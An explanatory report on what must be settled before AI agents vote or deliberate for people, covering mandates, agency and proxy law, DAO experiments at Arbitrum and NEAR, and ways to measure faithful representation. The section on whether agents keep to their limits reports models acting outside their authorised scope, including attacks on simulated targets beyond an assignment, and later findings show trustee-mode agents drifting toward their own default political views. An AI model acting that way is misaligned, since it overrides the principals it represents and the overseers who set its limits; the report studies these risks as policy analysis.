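# What Must Be in Place Before AI Agents Can Represent People in Collective Decisions

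## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone in a group decision

A representative agent is an AI system that votes, states opinions or bargains in a collective decision in the name of a particular person, the principal. The deciding body is the group or institution whose rules turn individual inputs into one decision, such as a shareholders' meeting, an online organisation or a city council that consults its residents. People have long sent other people to vote and speak for them. Software can now do some of this work, because a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) can take a description of someone's views, read a proposal and produce a vote or a written opinion.

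A voter who appoints a human proxy chooses among people who already hold opinions. In the game-theoretical study *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), a user instead personalises her AI representative by choosing how much to reveal about her preferences. The study considers decisions that have no objectively right answer.

Suppose a housing cooperative of 200 members has to vote on a 4,000-euro insulation levy. If every member read the proposal and voted, 110 would vote yes and 90 no. One member, Ana, lets an AI agent vote for her. An error by her agent alone would not change the result, but if eleven agents shared a fault that turned their members' votes from yes to no, the levy would fail by 99 to 101.

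### Four roles for AI in a collective decision

When an AI agent is an adviser, Ana still casts the vote herself. She might ask a chatbot to summarise the proposal or estimate how much it would save on her heating bill, and then fill in the ballot.

A mediator supports discussion among people who are present. The best-known example, the Habermas Machine, takes participants' written opinions, drafts a statement that the group might accept, and revises it after they criticise it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* asks how far such a system could ease the tension between broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality. Some researchers would limit AI to this kind of support. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper, favours tools that lower the barriers to taking part "without substituting machine judgment for human choice".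 Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT* that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so a better mediator does not help people who have no time to take part.

Simulation imitates people without involving them. The cooperative's board could have a model imitate all 200 members, based on their ages, incomes and an old survey, to see how the levy might fare before putting it to a vote. Low and Duys report in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that several companies, including Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru, build "digital twins" of individuals and whole populations to predict their behavior. The people being imitated have no say in how the model portrays them and no chance to correct it.

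A representative acts in Ana's name while she is absent, and the cooperative counts the result as her vote. The technology may be the same as in a simulation. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define digital representation as a kind of simulation in which the model must reproduce a person's behaviour closely enough for the decision procedure to yield an equivalent outcome. Ana's agent passes this test if the count comes out as it would have with her own ballot. But the test doesn't cover authority. A neighbour could train a model on Ana's messages in the building's group chat and predict her vote perfectly, and he would still have no right to cast it. Low and Duys acknowledge that working out a person's preferences does not give an agent her authority to act on them.

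It can also be hard to tell an agent that acts for someone from an adviser. Suppose Ana's chatbot fills in the ballot and she presses "approve" every time without reading. Formally, she has voted with advice, but the choice came from the software. It makes more sense to classify such a system by what its user does in practice than by its product description.

### How a representative agent works

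The usual design has four parts: a language model, a preference profile, access to the voting or discussion system, and a trigger that starts the agent.

The preference profile is the stored record of the principal's views. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes such agents for small investors. Their profiles would contain general background and specific policy preferences, collected at the start and updated as views change. The paper recommends open questions alongside multiple-choice ones, since a model that has a person's reasons has more information to use when a new kind of proposal comes up. On Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, the software interviews the user and writes what it extracts into a free-text memory file, which it then uses for every topic. Either way, a more accurate profile takes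 more of the principal's time. If Ana gives the interview five minutes, her agent will have to guess many of her views.

A developer can turn a profile into a vote by either prompting or fine-tuning a model. With prompting, all principals share one model, which receives the profile and the proposal together, so two principals' votes differ only if their profiles do. With fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model on examples of a person's past decisions. Fulay and colleagues expect fine-tuning to predict better on familiar subjects and perhaps worse on others. For example, a model tuned only on someone's votes about environmental policy may do badly on executive pay.

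Agents usually get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Habermolt uses the same API for the agents it hosts and for those that users run on their own systems, which may use a different model and interviewing method. A deciding body with a similar arrangement would receive valid ballots without knowing what had produced them.

The last part is the trigger. Ana can tell the agent to deal with a particular vote, or she can set a schedule. Low and colleagues call the scheduled version a "heartbeat". At intervals the user chooses, the agent goes through the open deliberations, joins those for which its memory of the user appears sufficient, and submits an opinion and a ranking of the candidate statements. Users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. This saves them time, but it also means that an error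 can stand for weeks before anyone looks.

At the scheduled time, the software would fetch the levy proposal and give it to the model along with Ana's profile. The model would return a yes or a no, with reasons if the designer has asked for them. The software would then submit the vote through the cooperative's system and send Ana a notice.

Between the model and the ballot there is a step that is easy to overlook. Fulay and colleagues describe the model's output as a probability,

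P(yes | *x*, *p*),

where *x* is the principal's profile and *p* the proposal. To find the support for a proposal among a fund's investors, they multiply each person's probability by that person's share of the money invested and add up the results. In the cooperative every member's share is 1/200. The designer can round each probability to a plain yes or no before adding, or leave it as it is, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose all 200 members used agents, and their profiles were so thin that the model could do no better than the overall split of opinion, giving each member a 0.55 chance of voting yes. With rounding, the levy passes by 200 to 0. Without it, the total is 110 to 90, which happens to be right, though Ana has now cast 0.55 of a yes vote, something no member who votes by hand can do.

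### The parties and what each can see

The arrangement involves Ana; the provider, which is the company or person that builds, hosts or operates her agent; the cooperative, which makes the decision and whose board is in charge of the vote; and the 199 other members. Because the agent is software, it cannot trust others or be held responsible for a mistake, so the people and organisations around it must decide whom to trust and take responsibility for mistakes.

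Ana, her neighbours and the board each see different things. Ana can read her profile and the notice of how the agent voted, but she has no practical way to examine the model, so she needs another reason to believe that it works for her. In a secret ballot, her neighbours see only the total and have to trust that each vote in it belongs to one member. The board sees a request with Ana's name on it, and it must be able to defend the result if the losing side challenges it.

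The provider sees more than any other party because it holds the member's profile, runs the model, and may do the same for dozens of other members. It may also have its own business interests, such as an advertising contract with an insulation firm. It mainly needs clear instructions and a settled limit to its responsibility. Without these, a careful company might decline to offer the service.

A safeguard that reassures one party can harm another. The board would like a full record of how Ana's vote came about, but that record would contain her political opinions and probably some information about her finances.

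### Why people want such agents

The main reason is that people have limited attention. In a large group, a single vote rarely changes the result, while reading the background papers takes an evening, so many people sensibly don't take part. Fulay and colleagues describe this problem among small shareholders, who face hundreds of proposals a year and leave the outcome to an unrepresentative few.

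The same complaint is common in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online body governed by votes of the people who hold its tokens, which are digital units recorded on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Holders propose and vote on changes to the organisation's software or on the use of its money, usually with one vote per token. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that a majority of token holders abstain, and that DAOs introduced delegation, which lets a holder assign votes to a more active participant, partly to relieve voting fatigue. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the foundation behind the NEAR blockchain have both proposed AI agents that would vote for token holders.

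Press accounts usually give DAO turnout as 15 to 25%. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, puts the average at around 20% and reports that there are more than 12,000 DAOs, managing roughly $28 billion. Academic estimates of member participation tend to be lower. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) found that a median of 4.16% of members had ever voted or submitted a proposal, with higher rates in smaller organisations. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review, cites one study with an average of about 6.3% and another in which turnout had fallen to 1 or 2% in the latest votes. DL News reported that median participation fell from one year to the next in five of six large DAOs.

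*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports higher average participation, about 64% in one family of DAOs, but it measured the share of voting power used rather than the share of members who voted. A few large holders who always vote can keep the share of voting power high even when few members vote, so the two measures should not be averaged together. The share of members who vote is a better guide to how many people go unheard, and it appears to be well below 20%.

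Company ballots provide clearer year-by-year data. Vanguard, an American investment company, runs funds that own shares on behalf of millions of people, and the funds normally decide how to vote those shares. Since 2023, its Investor Choice programme has let some investors pick a voting policy from a short menu, such as following the recommendations of each company's board, and the fund then votes their portion that way. Fulay and colleagues cite a take-up of 2% in the pilot. The programme's annual report (Vanguard, 2025) shows similar rates: 6,800 of 400,000 eligible investors took part in 2023, 40,000 of 2 million in 2024, and 82,000 of 4 million in 2025.

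In September, Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had grown more than sixfold, to 507,000. The programme had also opened to many more people. In February, Vanguard (2026) put the number of eligible investors at about 22 million, which makes the new participation rate roughly 2.3%. Participants account for $151 billion of about $4 trillion, a little under 4%.

All this is not enough to show demand for AI agents. In a Vanguard survey, 57% of investors said that voting-choice programmes interested them, but only about one in fifty signs up. Inconvenience explains some of the gap, since investors who could select a policy inside their own Vanguard account were twice as likely to do so as participants overall. But choosing from a menu takes less effort than teaching an agent one's views, and most investors who were shown the menu ignored it. An agent could, however, account for exceptions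 that a menu does not cover. Fulay and colleagues give the example of an investor who supports climate proposals in general but makes exceptions for the industry in which she works. No ready-made policy will fit her. It is still unknown how many people care enough to explain such exceptions to an agent.

Some token holders don't vote for reasons unrelated to attention. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting. In 14 of them, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than were registered to vote. Owners had placed the tokens there to trade or earn a return. Many of those services provide no way to register the tokens, and an agent that reads proposals cannot change that.

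When limited attention keeps people from voting, though, the outcome can go against what most of them want. If most of the cooperative's 200 members would back the levy but only 40 vote, 21 against and 19 for, it fails. Agents voting for the other 160 could correct this, provided that their votes should count. Ana, her neighbours and the board would first have to settle eight questions.

1. Ana, on the mandate: what have I allowed the agent to decide, for how long and within what limits?
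2. Ana, on fidelity: does it vote as I would have voted, and by what standard could anyone check?
3. The board, on verification: does a real, eligible member stand behind this ballot, and did she authorise it?
4. The neighbours, on one voice per person: can anybody send two agents, or vote once by agent and again by hand?
5. Ana, on loyalty: does the agent put my interests ahead of the provider's, and could someone else manipulate it?
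6. Ana, on oversight: can I see what it is doing, correct it, stop it or replace it while that still makes a difference?
7. The board, on accountability: if the agent misrepresents her, who has to explain what happened, and who bears the consequences?
8. The neighbours, on equal influence: does a member with a better agent, or more time to instruct it, count for more than the rest of us?

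## The mandate: what the agent has been authorised to do

A mandate is the authority a principal gives an agent to act on certain matters, for a certain time and within certain limits. Few people will write one down when they switch on a representative agent. Ana might tell hers, "Vote for me in the cooperative and keep my costs low," and leave it to work out the rest.

To give the agent a proper mandate, Ana would have to settle six things. She would decide which matters it may deal with, such as repairs and the yearly budget but not changes to the bylaws, and what it may do about them. Voting, speaking in the members' online discussion, bargaining with other members and committing Ana's money are separate powers, and she may want the agent to vote for her but not to publish arguments under her name. She would also decide how long the mandate lasts, for instance until the next annual meeting,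 and when the agent must stop and ask her, such as when a proposal would cost her more than 500 euros or when her profile contains nothing on the subject. The fifth decision is whether the agent may pass the task on to another agent or person, which lawyers call sub-delegation. Finally, she would need a way to revoke the mandate and have the board recognise the revocation, because switching off the agent's permission in an app doesn't help if the board keeps accepting its ballots.

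If the limits make the agent ask Ana too often, she gets back the work she wanted to be rid of. Still, bargaining probably needs tighter limits than voting. An agent that can bargain could promise Ana's vote on the insulation levy to a neighbour in return for his vote on bicycle storage. Once he has kept his side of the deal, Ana can't back out without cheating him.

A mandate is different from technical access, which often allows an agent to do more than the person has authorised. If Ana gives the software her password so that it can read proposals, it can also vote, though she never told it to. An API key, a code that identifies one program to another, may give the agent access to every ballot in the cooperative's system when Ana meant to include only those about repairs.

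Ana's permission isn't enough by itself either. The cooperative's members decide how people may vote, and if their bylaws require everyone to vote in person, Ana can't change that. So before the board counts her agent's ballot, it needs to know that she authorised the vote and that the bylaws let her send an agent. A signed digital record, called a delegation credential, could help prove that she authorised the vote, but the cooperative would still have to allow members to vote through agents.

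### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Courts have long dealt with agents who go beyond their instructions, and the rules they apply are a useful guide to what the cooperative's bylaws ought to settle. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), and other common-law countries have similar ones. The rules do not strictly cover Ana's agent, because a legal agent has to be a person or an organisation, and the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. They also developed more around contracts than votes, so the bylaws would come first.

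Suppose Ana has told her agent about repairs, heating and the budget. In March the board calls a vote on banning holiday lets, a subject she has never mentioned. The agent infers from her complaints about noise that she would favour a ban, and it votes yes.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants it to take an action, even if she never named that action. An instruction from Ana to "handle whatever comes up" probably covers the vote on holiday lets, but "handle repairs" doesn't, however well the agent guessed her opinion. "Vote for me in the cooperative" is less clear, since she could have meant every ballot or only the kind she had talked about. A human agent who is unsure can ask the principal. With software, Ana or the provider has to decide in advance how unsure the agent must be before it stops. It also makes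 little sense to ask what a program "believed", so a court would look at what Ana told the provider and what the provider could reasonably take her to mean.

Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. If Ana ticked a box on the board's own form to let her agent vote "on all matters", but privately told the agent to vote only on repairs, the board could rely on the form. The agent's vote on holiday lets would stand, and Ana would have to take up her complaint with the provider. The board could not rely on the provider's assurance alone that Ana had agreed, because an agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

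Apparent authority can also last after actual authority has ended. If Ana cancels the agent in the provider's app on Monday and nobody tells the board, a ballot the agent submits on Tuesday may still bind her.

Ratification is approval after the event. If Ana reads the notice, sees how the agent voted and tells the board that she stands by the vote, the law treats it as though she had authorised it beforehand. She has to know the material facts, so a notice she never opened would be weak evidence that she agreed.

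For votes, timing is a bigger problem. Suppose the ban passed 100 to 99, counting the agent's vote. If Ana can ratify that vote after the count, she can wait for the result and then decide whether her vote counts, which no other member can do. The Restatement rules out ratification that comes too late to be fair to third parties. A cooperative could apply the same idea by refusing ratification after the poll closes.

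### What the rules for human proxies assume

Company law is the nearest precedent for sending someone else to vote. Under the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, a shareholder may appoint another person, called a proxy, to attend, speak and vote at a meeting. The proxy need not own shares but must follow any instructions the shareholder gives. The shareholder can end the appointment any time before the meeting starts, unless the company's articles require earlier notice. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a proxy's appointment lapses after three years unless the appointment document sets a longer period.

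Software is not a legal person, so a British shareholder could not appoint it as her proxy. She could, however, let it fill in the voting instructions and name the chair of the meeting as her proxy. Formally, this is ordinary proxy voting, in which a person carries out a shareholder's wishes, but the form would not show that she had never read the instructions.

Public elections have stricter rules about who may hold a proxy and how many. In Great Britain, since the Elections Act 2022, one person may act for at most four voters. No more than two of them may be ordinary domestic voters, and the others must be overseas voters or people such as members of the armed forces. The person acting for them must also be entitled to vote. The French electoral code allows each holder two proxies, at most one of them drawn up in France, and the absent voter normally confirms her identity before a police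 officer or another official. The Dutch Elections Act has long set the limit at two, and the holder must cast those votes together with his own.

The rules on revocation also differ. British and French voters who have appointed a proxy can still vote in person if they reach the polling station before the proxy does. A Dutch voter who has signed over her polling card can take it back until the holder uses it, but she can't revoke a written proxy that she applied for through the municipality.

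Some of this suits software with little change. An agent can follow instructions, and its appointment can end on a fixed date. An online voting system can improve on the polling station by letting Ana replace her agent's ballot with her own at any time until the poll closes. The requirement that the holder be a voter fits poorly, because it assumes the holder has a stake in the result and something to lose by cheating. The Dutch rule about casting the votes together assumes a person who goes to one polling station once.

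The cap on proxies is harder to apply to agents. It is meant to stop anyone from collecting, buying or extorting a large block of votes. One provider could run separate agents for sixty members of the cooperative, all on the same model. If each agent counts as a proxy holder, each has one vote and the cap never applies, but if the provider counts as the holder, it has sixty votes, thirty times the Dutch limit. Counting the provider makes more sense given the cap's purpose, since one decision or mistake there can move all sixty votes.

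Many deliberative assemblies do not allow proxies. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American clubs and societies follow, treats proxy voting as incompatible with a membership that is personal and can't be transferred. It makes an exception for companies, whose voting rights pass to whoever buys the shares. Members of an assembly are supposed to hear the debate before they vote, and someone who sent a proxy with fixed instructions would miss any argument that might have changed her mind.

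The US House of Representatives departed from this principle during the pandemic. From May 2020 until the end of 2022, an absent member could vote through a colleague, who could act for up to ten others. The colleague needed exact instructions for each vote and had no discretion. Ana could give her agent the same narrow mandate and be fairly sure that it would not exceed it, but she would have to decide on every proposal herself, which is the time-consuming part.

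### Event Horizon at Arbitrum

In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, lent the voting power of 7 million ARB tokens from its treasury to a project named Event Horizon. The loan was meant to bring in more human voters, but within months AI agents were casting the votes.

Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) set out the mandate. The DAO would keep ownership of the tokens, and anyone who passed a check against duplicate accounts could claim a free Voter Pass. All 7 million votes would go whichever way the participating pass holders preferred, so each participant would control more votes when fewer took part. Event Horizon expected this to attract small holders who had stayed away because their few tokens made no difference. The pool would rank about 15th among Arbitrum's delegates, the people and organisations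 that vote with other holders' tokens.

This mandate was careful in several respects. It ran for one year, and renewing it would require a new decision. Any three members of a five-person committee could turn the pool's vote into an abstention. The DAO could take the tokens back through a poll on Snapshot, a service for voting off the blockchain, instead of using the slower on-chain procedure. According to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024), the DAO then replaced the committee with its Multisig Support Services (MSS), a team that manages wallets requiring several people's signatures.

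The mandate did not define success. In an earlier draft, Event Horizon asked for 5 million ARB and made the delegation depend on participation targets. The version that passed did not include that condition, and Event Horizon promised only to report figures twice a year.

Event Horizon (2024) announced in October that an average of 15.2 people had taken part in the pool's last five votes, up from about seven but far short of the few thousand it had hoped for. In December it told members that it was exploring AI agents that would vote according to their users' priorities, and that it wanted to work out the scope with the community. About five months into the programme, it announced that it had already switched to AI agents.

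Under the new system, a user answered a few questions in less than two minutes, and the resulting agent voted on her behalf until she told it otherwise. After somebody abused the pool with multiple identities, Event Horizon routed all voting through the agents, so a user who had made up her own mind had to tell her agent how to vote. Within two weeks, by Event Horizon's count, the number of voters rose from 10 to 150. That figure doesn't measure how many people looked at a proposal, because a user whose agent voted counted as a voter whether or not she had looked at it.

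One participant in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* called the announcement unacceptable and asked for a new vote. He argued that the DAO had approved a plan to empower people who had something to say, not to have agents vote on behalf of people with little interest. Event Horizon replied that its mission had always been to increase the number of voters, and that telling an agent to vote yes was no different from pressing a button marked yes. It had already argued that 1,000 agents representing their users with 95% accuracy were better than ten people representing themselves perfectly.

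The disagreement was about whether the DAO had approved a purpose or a method. If it had approved only the purpose of having more people's wishes counted, Event Horizon could claim some freedom in how to achieve it. But the original proposal supports Event Horizon's critics. Event Horizon had justified giving small holders so much power by saying it would go to "people showing up to vote". An agent votes whether or not its user is still paying attention, so after the switch to agents the pool no longer rewarded effort. The comparison with a button is fair when a user tells her agent what to do about a particular proposal, but not when agents work out votes for themselves, which was the reason for having them.

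Event Horizon's users had agreed to let agents vote for them, but the tokens belonged to the DAO, which had lent them for a stated use. The users could not approve a different use on the DAO's behalf.

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research organisation and Arbitrum delegate, asked the DAO to ratify Event Horizon's move to agents and reconsider its voting power. L2BEAT thought the move was a good approach but outside the scope of the original proposal. It offered three options: keep the delegation at 7 million ARB, cut it to 100,000, or revoke it. With 100,000 ARB, Event Horizon would still be a delegate of meaningful size but could not decisively swing a vote. Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal and left the amount to L2BEAT and the other delegates.

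The delegates complained mostly about the process. Lampros DAO, a governance group that had supported the original plan and sent new users to the pool, asked where the promised half-yearly report was and argued that voting by agents deserved its own proposal. In the same thread, *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, another delegate saw no harm from the delegation in nearly a year but could not tell how the agents decided or where to find their voting record. He leaned towards a cut, perhaps only to 500,000 or a million. GFX Labs (2025) advised its followers to vote for the 100,000 option. It considered 7 million too much to leave on "a speculative use case" and noted that the DAO could add votes back later.

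The cut to 100,000 ARB was the most popular option, and more than 3% of the votable supply took part. According to an update in the proposal's thread, the MSS then started to return 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. One voter in the thread gave "mandate drift" as the first reason for the cut, but conceded that the DAO had never set clear objectives, which made it hard to judge whether Event Horizon had failed. In agency law terms, the DAO ratified the switch and narrowed the authority in one step. Event Horizon could keep using agents, but with about 1.4% of its previous votes.

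Event Horizon also sought a new and wider mandate. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* listed automated voting alongside many other services, such as imitating well-known delegates and scoring grant applications. One reader asked what a vote on it would decide. Others asked for a defined scope of work, or wanted the DAO to spread voting power over several competing providers so that no single company captured it. Event Horizon replied that it built software and did not want to run a grants programme for its rivals.

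In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves gives a different account of how the delegation ended. He writes that it expired around September 2025 and that the community declined to renew it, and he praises the time limit as a mechanism that worked.

The forum record contradicts this. The June vote had removed nearly all the voting power by September 2025, but the remaining 100,000 ARB did not lapse. Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* still listed Event Horizon among the active initiatives for September to December. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a page on a site that tracks DAO votes, shows the pool voting in an Arbitrum council election until 3 December. On 31 March 2026, the Arbitrum Foundation still counted 100,000 ARB in Event Horizon's wallet. The Foundation reported that it ended the delegation and returned the tokens between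 April and June.

The year ran out, but the votes stayed delegated for at least another six months. L2BEAT's options had set a new amount but no new end date. More importantly, the delegation did not end automatically. The tokens would remain delegated until people with control of the wallet signed a transaction, and in the meantime the DAO had wound down the MSS and passed its wallets to the Foundation. Recall by a vote took two weeks from the start of the discussion, whereas the expiry date had no effect. By then the amount was too small to do much damage. It would be safer for Ana if the cooperative's system blocked her agent on the day her mandate ends, unless she has renewed it.

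### NEAR's plan to extend authority in stages

The Near Foundation, the organisation behind the NEAR blockchain, planned in its *AI Governance Product Roadmap* to give its agents authority in three stages, each with its own product. By the end of 2025, agents would support human decisions through a dashboard that screens proposals. In the first quarter of 2026, an agent would vote as a delegate. In the second quarter, a "manager agent" would add and remove members of groups within the DAO.

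The foundation stressed that the manager agent would only determine who makes decisions, not make them itself. This is arguably the widest of the three mandates, since whoever picks a committee's members has considerable influence over its decisions.

At first, the delegate agent would have voted on the basis of the dashboard's evaluations, which initially covered points such as a proposal's clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's strategy. Holders who delegated to it would have been backing a common policy, much like investors who choose one from Vanguard's menu. More personal versions, with a private memory of their user, were to come later. The foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* had been more ambitious and included personal "digital twins", but readers complained that it tried to do too much.

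Introducing agents in stages is sensible, because people can watch an agent give advice before they let it vote. The NEAR Foundation's plan, however, gave each product a target quarter but set no level of accuracy that the agent had to reach before it received more power. One commenter thought it was too early to let an agent vote with much weight and suggested a limit. Arbitrum ended up with roughly that approach after starting with 7 million tokens. Lane Rettig, a researcher at the foundation, told Cointelegraph that there should always be a human in the loop (*Near Foundation Plans AI Delegates to Solve DAO Voter Apathy*).

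The foundation has released an early version of the dashboard, but it's less clear what became of the rest. Near Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026 schedules work on delegates' experience, on-chain execution and procedural transparency, but no delegate agent. House of Stake, NEAR's governance body, doesn't mention one either in its plan for April to December 2026. These omissions don't prove that the foundation dropped the idea, particularly as the AI roadmap belonged to a separate research team, but both target dates have passed.

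House of Stake paused its formal role for approved human delegates. Of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens for voting rights, only 139 had delegated to anyone else. Most of these holders apparently wanted to vote themselves, so few of them might have chosen an AI delegate.

### Whether agents keep to their limits

Event Horizon's agents did what the company had built them to do, but the company itself went beyond the mandate. An agent can also exceed its mandate without anyone deciding that it should, and evidence from 2026 suggests that more capable models do not reliably stay within bounds. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks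 in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that an earlier model in the same series, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

That model had powerful tools and a difficult technical task, and a single case can't show how often agents do such things. A program that reads a proposal and returns a yes or a no can go wrong in far fewer ways. But a representative agent can exceed its mandate without hacking anything. It could vote on a subject that Ana had excluded, or publish a comment when she had authorised only votes. On Habermolt, the agent joins a discussion if its memory of the user appears sufficient, so the software partly judges its own authority.

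Ana could instruct her agent to stay away from the bylaws, but this protects her only as long as the model obeys. It would be better to enforce the limit outside the model. The cooperative could issue her agent a key that lets it vote, but not comment, on repairs and the budget, and that expires at the annual meeting. If the agent tried to vote on holiday lets, the system would reject the ballot and notify Ana. The board would still have to label every proposal correctly. A plan to pay for repairs by changing the bylaws would belong under both headings, and someone would have to decide whether the agent may vote on it.

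## Faithful representation and how to measure it

An agent can stay within its mandate and still vote the wrong way. Fidelity is how closely an agent's actions match what its principal would have done, and measuring it requires first defining "would have done". Ana might vote differently in a hurry, after an evening with the documents, or on the advice of someone who knows her finances.

### Three standards

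Under the delegate model, the agent casts the vote Ana would cast with her current opinions and knowledge. Another standard is the vote she would cast if she had studied the proposal. Under the trustee model, the agent casts the vote it judges to be in her interests, even if she would disagree.

Suppose Ana has seen only the headline figure of 4,000 euros. She would vote no, so a delegate agent votes no. According to the documents, the insulation would save her about 500 euros a year. She means to stay for at least ten years, so she would vote yes if she read them. A trustee agent with access to her bank balance might still vote no, because the levy would use up her savings and her job is insecure. The two agents would then cast the same vote for different reasons. If the board let members pay in instalments, the trustee agent would switch to yes, while the delegate agent would keep voting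 no until Ana heard about the offer and changed her mind.

The best-known defence of the trustee model is Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them, and a representative who gave it up to please them would betray them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks whether AI representatives should follow the same principle. One difference is that Burke's voters could question him and vote him out at the next election.

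The informed standard appears in Fulay and colleagues' paper on shareholder voting. They hope agents will eventually predict how investors would vote with much more time and knowledge. They connect this to "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should follow the wishes people would have if they were better informed and more rational.

The same paper lists five things to look for in a system of shareholder representation:

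1. It reflects each investor's particular priorities instead of making her accept a bundle.
2. It captures and carries out her preferences accurately.
3. It draws on the preferences she would have after learning about the proposal and thinking it over.
4. It is cheap and quick enough for millions of people.
5. It encourages them to understand the issues and take part.

Accuracy and informed preferences conflict when Ana's current opinion differs from the one she would reach after reading about the issue. Keeping her effort low can also conflict with engagement, because she learns little from an agent that requires little effort from her.

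Some proposals mix the standards. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that reflects their political opinions and also brings expertise, much as a hired lawyer does. But a lawyer who thinks her client is mistaken can say so and let the client decide, whereas an agent that votes while its principal is asleep has to follow either the principal's opinion or its own assessment when the two conflict.

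The standards also differ in how easy they are to test. A tester can compare a delegate agent's vote with a ballot that Ana fills in herself. To test the informed standard, they can give some principals the documents and an evening to read them, and then ask for their votes. The trustee standard has no such ballot, because somebody other than Ana has to decide what her interests are. This makes the delegate model the safer default, and Ana's agent should use more judgement only if she chooses that.

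### Equivalent outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that judging a representative by how closely it imitates the person demands both too much and too little. Ana's agent could word her objection differently and have the same effect, so exact imitation is unnecessary. But close imitation may not be enough, because a small difference in an early remark can change how the others reply, and errors build up over several rounds of discussion.

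This is why their definition asks only for an equivalent outcome. Let π\* be the way the real participants behave, π̃ the same group with agents in place of some or all of them, and τ the decision procedure. Each combination leads to an outcome ω, with some randomness, and *Q*(ω) records how much each participant values that outcome. The agents' failure to represent the group is

max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω) | π\*, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π̃, τ] ),

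where E is the expected value and *L* measures the distance between the two results. Taking the maximum means that the agents are judged on their worst case among the procedures and valuations that the tester considers. If the distance is zero, the agents represent the group perfectly, however differently they may talk.

How strict this test is depends on which procedures the tester includes. Suppose Ana favours the levy and her agent votes no. Under simple majority rule the levy passes by 109 to 91 instead of 110 to 90, so the outcome is the same and the agent passes the test. If the tester adds a rule requiring 110 yes votes, the agent fails because its vote defeats the levy. A test based only on the cooperative's usual rule would nearly always let an agent vote against its principal, because her vote is rarely decisive.

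Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people had used the Habermas Machine to work out a shared statement on a political question. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 30 billion, to write the participants' critiques of the machine's first draft. They set aside 330 discussions, with 462 participants, for testing.

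The agents replaced people only at the critique stage. They received the opinion that each participant had just written on the same question, so they never had to guess which side the participant was on. Both conditions made their task easier than the one Ana's agent faces.

When fine-tuned agents wrote the critiques, the participants' estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. A larger model also compared the new statements with the originals. When an agent replaced one participant, even the weakest agent, a small model without fine-tuning, came within 13% of the best possible score. When agents replaced the whole group, it fell 30% short, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques when only one participant was replaced. Ignoring unusual opinions limits the damage one bad agent can do, but it also makes bad representatives appear more faithful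 than they are.

In the experiment, agents did best when they had the participant's written opinions and critiques on other questions. They did much worse with only demographic facts, or only scores for how far she agreed with other proposals. This supports asking Ana for her reasons when designing her profile.

Another model estimated participants' approval, so no participant said whether an agent had represented her well. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the most solid test. They built the agents for simulation and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

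### When a model judges someone's interests

For *From Delegates to Trustees*, the researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted on policies in each person's name. In the delegate condition, a model simply predicted the person's vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100. One version of the method asked for a score for each of six five-year periods and combined them as

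*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the later years count. The agent votes for the option with the higher *U*.

Suppose a model scores the levy for Ana at 30, 45, 60, 65, 65 and 65 if she votes yes, and at 55, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50 if she votes no. Her agent votes no if α is 0.8 and yes if α is 0.9, so her vote depends on her value of α, which she has probably never considered.

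The researchers also asked each model how it would vote without any biography. These default votes leaned liberal on contested issues such as immigration and healthcare. When the models acted as delegates, Claude Sonnet's votes on contested issues matched its defaults 57% of the time, and GPT-4o's matched 63% of the time. When the models acted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term, the figures rose to 72% and 83%.

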